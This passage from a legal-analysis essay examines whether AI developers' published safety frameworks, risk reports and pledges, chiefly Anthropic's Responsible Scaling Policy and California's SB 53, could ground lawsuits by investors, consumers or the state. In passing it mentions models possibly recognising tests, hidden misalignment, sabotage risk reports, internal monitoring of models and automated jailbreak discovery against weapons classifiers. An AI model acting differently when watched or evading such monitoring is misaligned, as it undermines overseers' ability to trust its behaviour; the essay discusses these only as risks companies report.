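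Another of Anthropic's promises could be more useful to plaintiffs. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company commits either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore keep the promise by dropping the safeguard and saying so. If it drops the safeguard and the next report doesn't mention the change, however, a reader could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. Under *Macquarie*, investors can't sue over silence that has no special significance, but a promise to report changes gives silence a meaning.

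### What researchers found in twelve frameworks

The most thorough study of the wording is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

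Anthropic scored 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A developer that says it "may consider" a pause has promised nothing, since it is free not to consider one. Pausing "as appropriate" is a slightly stronger promise, but a plaintiff would have to prove that the developer thought a pause was appropriate and went ahead anyway. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without any measurable definition.

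Several companies also measured their risks against those of competitors. This gives a court a benchmark, as "exceeds American safety standards" did in the car seat case. But unlike the legal standards in that case, this benchmark can be lowered by competitors. If all developers weaken their safeguards together, each can truthfully say that it is no riskier than the others.

The scores do not predict how lawsuits would turn out. Companies often scored badly because they had written nothing on a subject, which is not deception. Anthropic's higher score may even mean more legal exposure, since it has made more claims that someone could check. For example, it scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, where the median was zero. If it left that post empty for a year while its policy said someone held it, a plaintiff would have a much better case than against a company that had never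 mentioned the post.

The earlier promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024 also did not say what would count as keeping them. So *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and scores 16 companies on them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

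A court would face the same difficulty as the researchers, and a judge who had to invent a test for "empower" would probably call the word puffery. A low score also doesn't prove that a company broke its pledge. Eleven of the companies got zero for protecting their *model weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. A plaintiff would have to find out what the company actually did.

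### A commitment that became looser

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, effective May 2025, called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

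Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. It now separates its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. That may be right as policy, but the change matters in a lawsuit because Anthropic can't breach what is now only a recommendation.

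The old wording let Anthropic decide which risks were acceptable, so it was less firm than it sounds. Still, a plaintiff could have used it against a company that released a dangerous model with no safeguards. The revision is hard to attack as deception because Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons. Earlier versions had also warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A plaintiff would need evidence that Anthropic had privately given up the commitment while still advertising it.

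A smaller change shows why companies loosen their wording. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Anthropic (2026) keeps this account on its website, along with three other cases in which the company did not follow its policy to the letter. A three-day delay would not matter to investors, but a company that had promised only to test its models "regularly" would have had no missed deadline to report.

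Version 3.4 tightens the policy in one respect, by requiring Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions in a public Risk Report. But the unredacted report, which previously had to go to all staff with ordinary clearance, now has to go to "at least 200" employees. That is a weaker safeguard, though a court could easily check whether Anthropic had met it.

### One pledge in six versions

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer publishes its safety framework in January. It sincerely intends to test all its models that year for whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. It releases eight models, but in June a manager skips the test on the most capable one to meet a launch date and tells the chief executive a week later. In December the chief executive approves an annual safety report. The following February a newspaper reveals that the test was skipped, and the stock falls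 10%.

The first five sentences below come from the January framework and the sixth from the December report. The percentages are rough estimates of the chance that a claim over each sentence alone would survive a motion to dismiss, based on the rulings in earlier sections. The state is California, and the framework is the one SB 53 requires.

| Sentence | Investors | Consumers | State |
|---|---|---|---|
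| 1. "Safety is core to who we are." | Under 5% | Under 5% | 10% |
| 2. "We aim to test every model for biological weapons risk before release." | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 3. "We believe our testing before release is thorough." | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 4. "Before release, we will test every model that we judge to be highly capable." | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| 5. "We will test every model for biological weapons risk before release." | 10% | 10% | 85% |
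| 6. "We tested every model released this year for biological weapons risk before release." | 80% | 30% | 90% |

The first sentence is almost identical to Norfolk Southern's statement that safety was "part of who we are", which the Second Circuit held was too general. The state's chances are slightly better because a judge might read the sentence as part of a wider campaign, as happened to Meta. The state's chances would improve a lot if it could also sue over a specific false statement.

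The second sentence was true, and the seven completed tests help to prove it. Earth Island argued against Coca-Cola that a stated aim implies real steps towards it. That argument doesn't help against a company that took nearly all of those steps.

The third statement was a sincere opinion with a reasonable basis in January, when the developer had not skipped any testing. The same statement would be much riskier in December, because readers would assume that the chief executive knew of no important model that had gone untested. If that assumption were false, the opinion could be misleading under *Omnicare*.

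If nobody recorded a judgment about the June model, the developer can use the fourth sentence to argue that it had no duty to test a model it had never judged to be highly capable. The state would reply that following the framework includes making the judgment. This is the better reading, since otherwise a developer could avoid its duties by not considering whether they apply, but a judge reluctant to impose penalties under an unclear rule might not adopt it.

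The fifth promise is the firmest, but the investors still have only a small chance of winning. The developer meant what it wrote, and as a listed company it could also claim the safe harbor. The state doesn't have to prove deception, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks.

The state's advantage depends on which document contains the sentence. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, one of which is the Frontier Compliance Framework named on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). If the fifth sentence appeared only in a voluntary policy, the state would probably have to argue that it was deceptive, and its chances might fall to about 20%. A developer can thus keep its more ambitious promises separate from the ones the state can enforce.

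The sixth sentence is false because a single exception disproves "every", and the chief executive knew about the exception. The developer would have difficulty arguing that investors don't care about one test, since the model was its best and the stock fell 10% on the news. If the chief executive had not known, the investors' chances might drop to 35%, since they would have to show that approving the report without checking was reckless. The state's chances would hardly change, because under SB 53 the developer would need to show that its statement was reasonable as well as honest.

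Consumers would have a weak claim even over the sixth sentence. Most subscribers never read a safety report, and those who do would have to show that they lost money because of it. A parent who buys a defective car seat can show a loss more easily, because the child did not get the protection the parent paid for. But a subscriber gets the same chatbot whether or not the developer tested it for biological weapons risk, and the danger falls mostly on other people. A hospital that required the report before signing a contract would have a better case.

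The estimates for the first two sentences are the most reliable because courts have ruled on very similar wording. The state's figures for the fourth and fifth are the least reliable because they depend on a statute that has been in force for less than a year.

A seventh version would fall between the last two. If the developer had written "We test every model before release" in October, the sentence would have described its current practice, and the June model would contradict it. The developer could call that an isolated lapse, as SolarWinds did with its password policy, but the word "every" weakens this defense, so investors might have a 60% chance. Changing "We test" to "We will test" would cut that to about 10%.

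### Why a false report is easier to attack than a broken promise

The test skipped in June breaks the January promise and makes the December report false. But a court judges each statement as of the day the company made it, so to show that the promise was false, investors have to prove that the developer did not intend to keep it or knew that it couldn't. The skipped test is only indirect evidence of that, because it has many innocent explanations, including a later change of plan or a careless manager. For the December report, investors need to prove that the test was skipped and that the chief executive knew this in December. Test logs and emails can establish both.

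The safe harbor widens the gap between promises and reports, since it can protect a promise about future conduct but not a report of past conduct. A developer can also revise a promise before breaking it, but it can't change the past events a report describes. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets its board approve a revision as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

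One of Anthropic's goals shows how a promise can turn into a report. In February 2026, the company set out to build a method for finding *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that work against the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to perform at least as well as the combined efforts of all participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such tricks. Anthropic aimed to finish by January 1, 2027, and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. Version 3.4 of its policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments". Investors would have had almost no grounds to sue if the project had failed.

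On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had completed the goal early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The hedges in the goal do not protect this claim, because anyone with access to the results could check it. They could compare what the system found with what the bug bounty participants found, and see whether the comparison also covered chemical weapons, as the goal did. There is no sign that the report is wrong.

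A compliance report can also include an opinion. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6, "consistent with that commitment", and that claim can be checked. Anthropic also said it had determined that the model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, which is an opinion. It added that crossing the threshold was getting harder to rule out, and that ruling it out required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. That admission makes the opinion much harder to attack, because readers know how weak its basis is.

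### The riskier documents

If this reasoning is right, a developer's main legal risk with investors comes more from the documents that describe what it has done than from its framework. These include *system cards*, which report the tests and safeguards for a particular model, and Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover all its public models and some internal ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains both well-protected and poorly protected statements. Its main conclusions are hedged opinions, such as that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely". It also lists reasons these conclusions might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Under *Omnicare*, investors would struggle to challenge such an opinion. But the report also describes how Anthropic monitors its models' activity inside the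 company and restricts what they can reach. If a developer described monitoring that was not running, a list of uncertainties about its models would not excuse the mistake. The mistake would also undermine the developer's opinion about risk, since readers would assume that the opinion took working monitors into account.

Anthropic's governance promises would help plaintiffs prove what its leaders knew, because they create the kind of record that Boeing's investors lacked. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, the company must document its findings, and the board receives an update every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A developer that ignored an employee's warning would therefore leave written evidence. These are still good safeguards, and a developer that follows them honestly has less to fear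 from a lawsuit because it should learn of problems before it publishes a report.

Statements to the press can carry the same risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is a listed company's statement about the present, and it matters to investors because new models bring in revenue. The words "general" and "advanced" narrow the claim somewhat, since giving a model to a few selected customers would not contradict it. A stated reason can also be false. If a developer blamed safety for a delay caused by a chip shortage, the explanation would be a misstatement even though the delay was real, as the directors' explanation for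 their loan was in *Edgington*.

The amounts at stake differ as well. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A 10% fall from the valuation reported in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) would erase $150 billion. Investors could recover only the losses they could trace to a false statement, but even 1% of $150 billion is $1.5 billion.

This gives developers that want to avoid investor lawsuits an incentive to make bold promises and then say little about whether they kept them. Wang and colleagues want companies to publish evidence of what they did to meet each commitment, which would help the public but also give plaintiffs more material to use in court. State laws now require reports, which reduces the problem.

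A developer can also protect itself by admitting when it has broken its framework. If the December report had said "We tested seven of the eight models we released", investors could not have called it false. The state could have used the admission under SB 53, but the penalty would be small compared with the cost of a fraud suit, so an executive who understood the law would disclose the missing test. The decision is harder when disclosure would itself cause the stock to fall.

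### Advertising, private companies and expert readers

One reply open to developers is that a framework is a technical policy, not advertising, and that few customers read it before they subscribe. This would be a good defense against a competitor suing under the Lanham Act, which covers only commercial advertising. The California judges held that Uber's answers to reporters fell outside the statute, and a policy on catastrophic risk is at least as far from a sales pitch. The reply is weaker if the company's sales staff send the framework to business customers.

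The argument that a safety framework is not an advertisement has little force in suits by investors or under SB 53. Investors can sue over a public document that a company wrote for someone else, as the SolarWinds ruling shows. SB 53 covers false statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they are advertisements. A developer could still raise a free speech defense, which would be more likely to succeed for an opinion about the future of AI than for a false account of its own tests.

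Another reply is that several developers are not publicly traded, though after the stock offerings of 2026 OpenAI is the main one left. Section 10(b) covers private sales of shares, so a private company can still commit securities fraud. But the buyers can't invoke a presumption that they relied on a market price, so each would have to show that the statement influenced them. Large investors in private companies usually ask their own questions before they buy, and what they were told privately would probably matter more than a published framework.

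A listed developer could also argue that its warnings cancel out its assurances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone who has read that can hardly claim to have thought the business was safe. But a warning about what AI might do would not reveal that the company had skipped a particular test. An investor might even rely more on a report of completed tests after reading such a warning.

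The argument from expert readers favors plaintiffs more often, because a specialist may recognize a definite claim in what a judge takes for jargon. For example, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mention security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level defined by the research organization RAND. If a developer claimed to have reached that level, a court could treat the claim as specific, like Cruise's "Level 4 autonomy". Plaintiffs can explain such terms in their complaint rather than wait for expert testimony at trial.

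Other terms are harder to classify, such as the "strong argument" that a risk is under control, which Anthropic often refers to. Safety researchers have developed standards for such arguments and might agree that a particular one was weak, but a judge would probably call "strong" a matter of opinion. Investors could reply that the market includes analysts who understand the field and whose trades affect the price.

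Stelling and colleagues, specialists who read twelve frameworks line by line, criticized many commitments as so vague that it was difficult to tell whether companies had kept them. A developer could cite this criticism in court as evidence that no reasonable reader would have relied on those commitments.
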